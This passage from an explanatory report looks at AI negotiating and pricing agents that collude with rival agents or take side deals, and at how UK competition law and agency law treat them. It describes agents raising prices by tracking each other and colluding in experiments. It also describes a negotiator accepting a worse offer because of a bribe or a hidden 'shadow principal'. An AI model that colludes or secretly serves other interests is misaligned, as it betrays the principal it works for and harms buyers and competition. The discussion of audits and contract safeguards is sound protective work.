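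Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing agents from different developers, but the evidence that this helps is uneven. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers usually lowered prices. In the Cournot experiment, however, mixed pairs divided the market about as much as identical ones, and in Cahyono's game collusion usually returned with a newcomer from another developer. A second vendor is useful for comparing results but doesn't guarantee independence.

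Governance measures include rotating staff and keeping auditors separate from the people they audit. Some procurement authorities also require bidders to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors. The certificate makes a later prosecution easier, though it can't prevent a secret agreement. A vendor could sign a similar certificate stating which other clients its negotiator serves and what information it shares between them.

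### Competition law

In the UK, the main rule against cartels is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the national regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the prohibition applies only if there is an agreement between businesses or a "concerted practice", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Two online poster sellers broke competition law by agreeing not to undercut each other and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. If two motor-makers' negotiators agreed to offer the buyer nothing better than P4, their firms would probably be in similar legal trouble.

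Programs that reach high prices by watching each other are harder to deal with. Prompers, Ford and colleagues, who are lawyers at Linklaters, note in *Agentic AI* that parallel conduct isn't unlawful without an agreement or concerted practice. The CMA can still intervene through a market investigation, which can lead to remedies without proof that the firms had an understanding.

Firms can't escape liability by blaming the software. Prompers and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines under which an algorithm remains under the control of the firm using it, as an employee does, and the firm is liable for the algorithm's actions. These guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law and aren't legislation. In the UK, a cartel can cost a business up to 10% of its annual turnover. Vendors may be liable too, for example if they advise rival businesses on prices using confidential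 information from each.

UK consumer law takes the same approach. In March 2026, the CMA published guidance stating that the rules apply to AI agents' conduct just as they do to people's, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). These rules would protect someone buying a folding bike from a shop's agent, but not a firm buying motors for its business.

Most of the ideas for dealing with more autonomous agents are still proposals, and none of those described here is binding. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) discusses asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusion. It also considers basing liability less on intent and more on design choices and oversight, and reports suggestions that authorities should have a right to audit systems afterwards. Jain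 and Kiran want firms to disclose the prompts they use for pricing.

Competition law also limits the audit. If the auditor compares the motor buyer's results with those of competing buyers, the contract prices could be sensitive information, which the CMA warns businesses not to share, even through a consultant or software. But the OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that overly strict rules can discourage legitimate collaboration. Having an independent auditor collect the prices and report only whether the negotiator passed would be less risky, though the buyers should still take legal advice first.

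### A party's claim over a side deal

Cartel law fits the bribe for P4 poorly, because the buyer and the supplier aren't competitors and the victim is one of the two firms that signed the agreement. Agency law fits better, because it has long dealt with representatives who take secret payments from the other side.

The English case *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014) is a close human equivalent. Cedar negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for the buyers and, without their informed consent, also received €10 million from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the buyers. A party betrayed in this way can usually cancel the contract as well.

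These remedies depend on a duty of loyalty, which Cedar owed to its clients. A program can't owe a legal duty, so the motor buyer would have to show that its vendor owed one, which may be difficult. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), lenders had paid car dealers commissions for arranging loans. The Supreme Court held that the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty, so the bribery claims failed. A vendor could argue that, like the dealers, it was only selling a product.

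There may also be no payment to recover. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent serves while appearing to work only for its user. If the motor buyer's negotiator accepted P4 because its vendor had trained it to favour another client, the supplier paid nothing. The buyer's claim would then depend mainly on what the vendor had promised.

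The buyer should therefore settle this when it hires the negotiator. The hiring contract can require the vendor to act only in the buyer's interest, disclose payments from other firms and conflicts with other clients, keep complete logs, and give an auditor access to them. It can also set the compensation for a proven side deal, such as the difference between the contract the negotiator signed and the best offer it refused. For P4, that would be $13,000.
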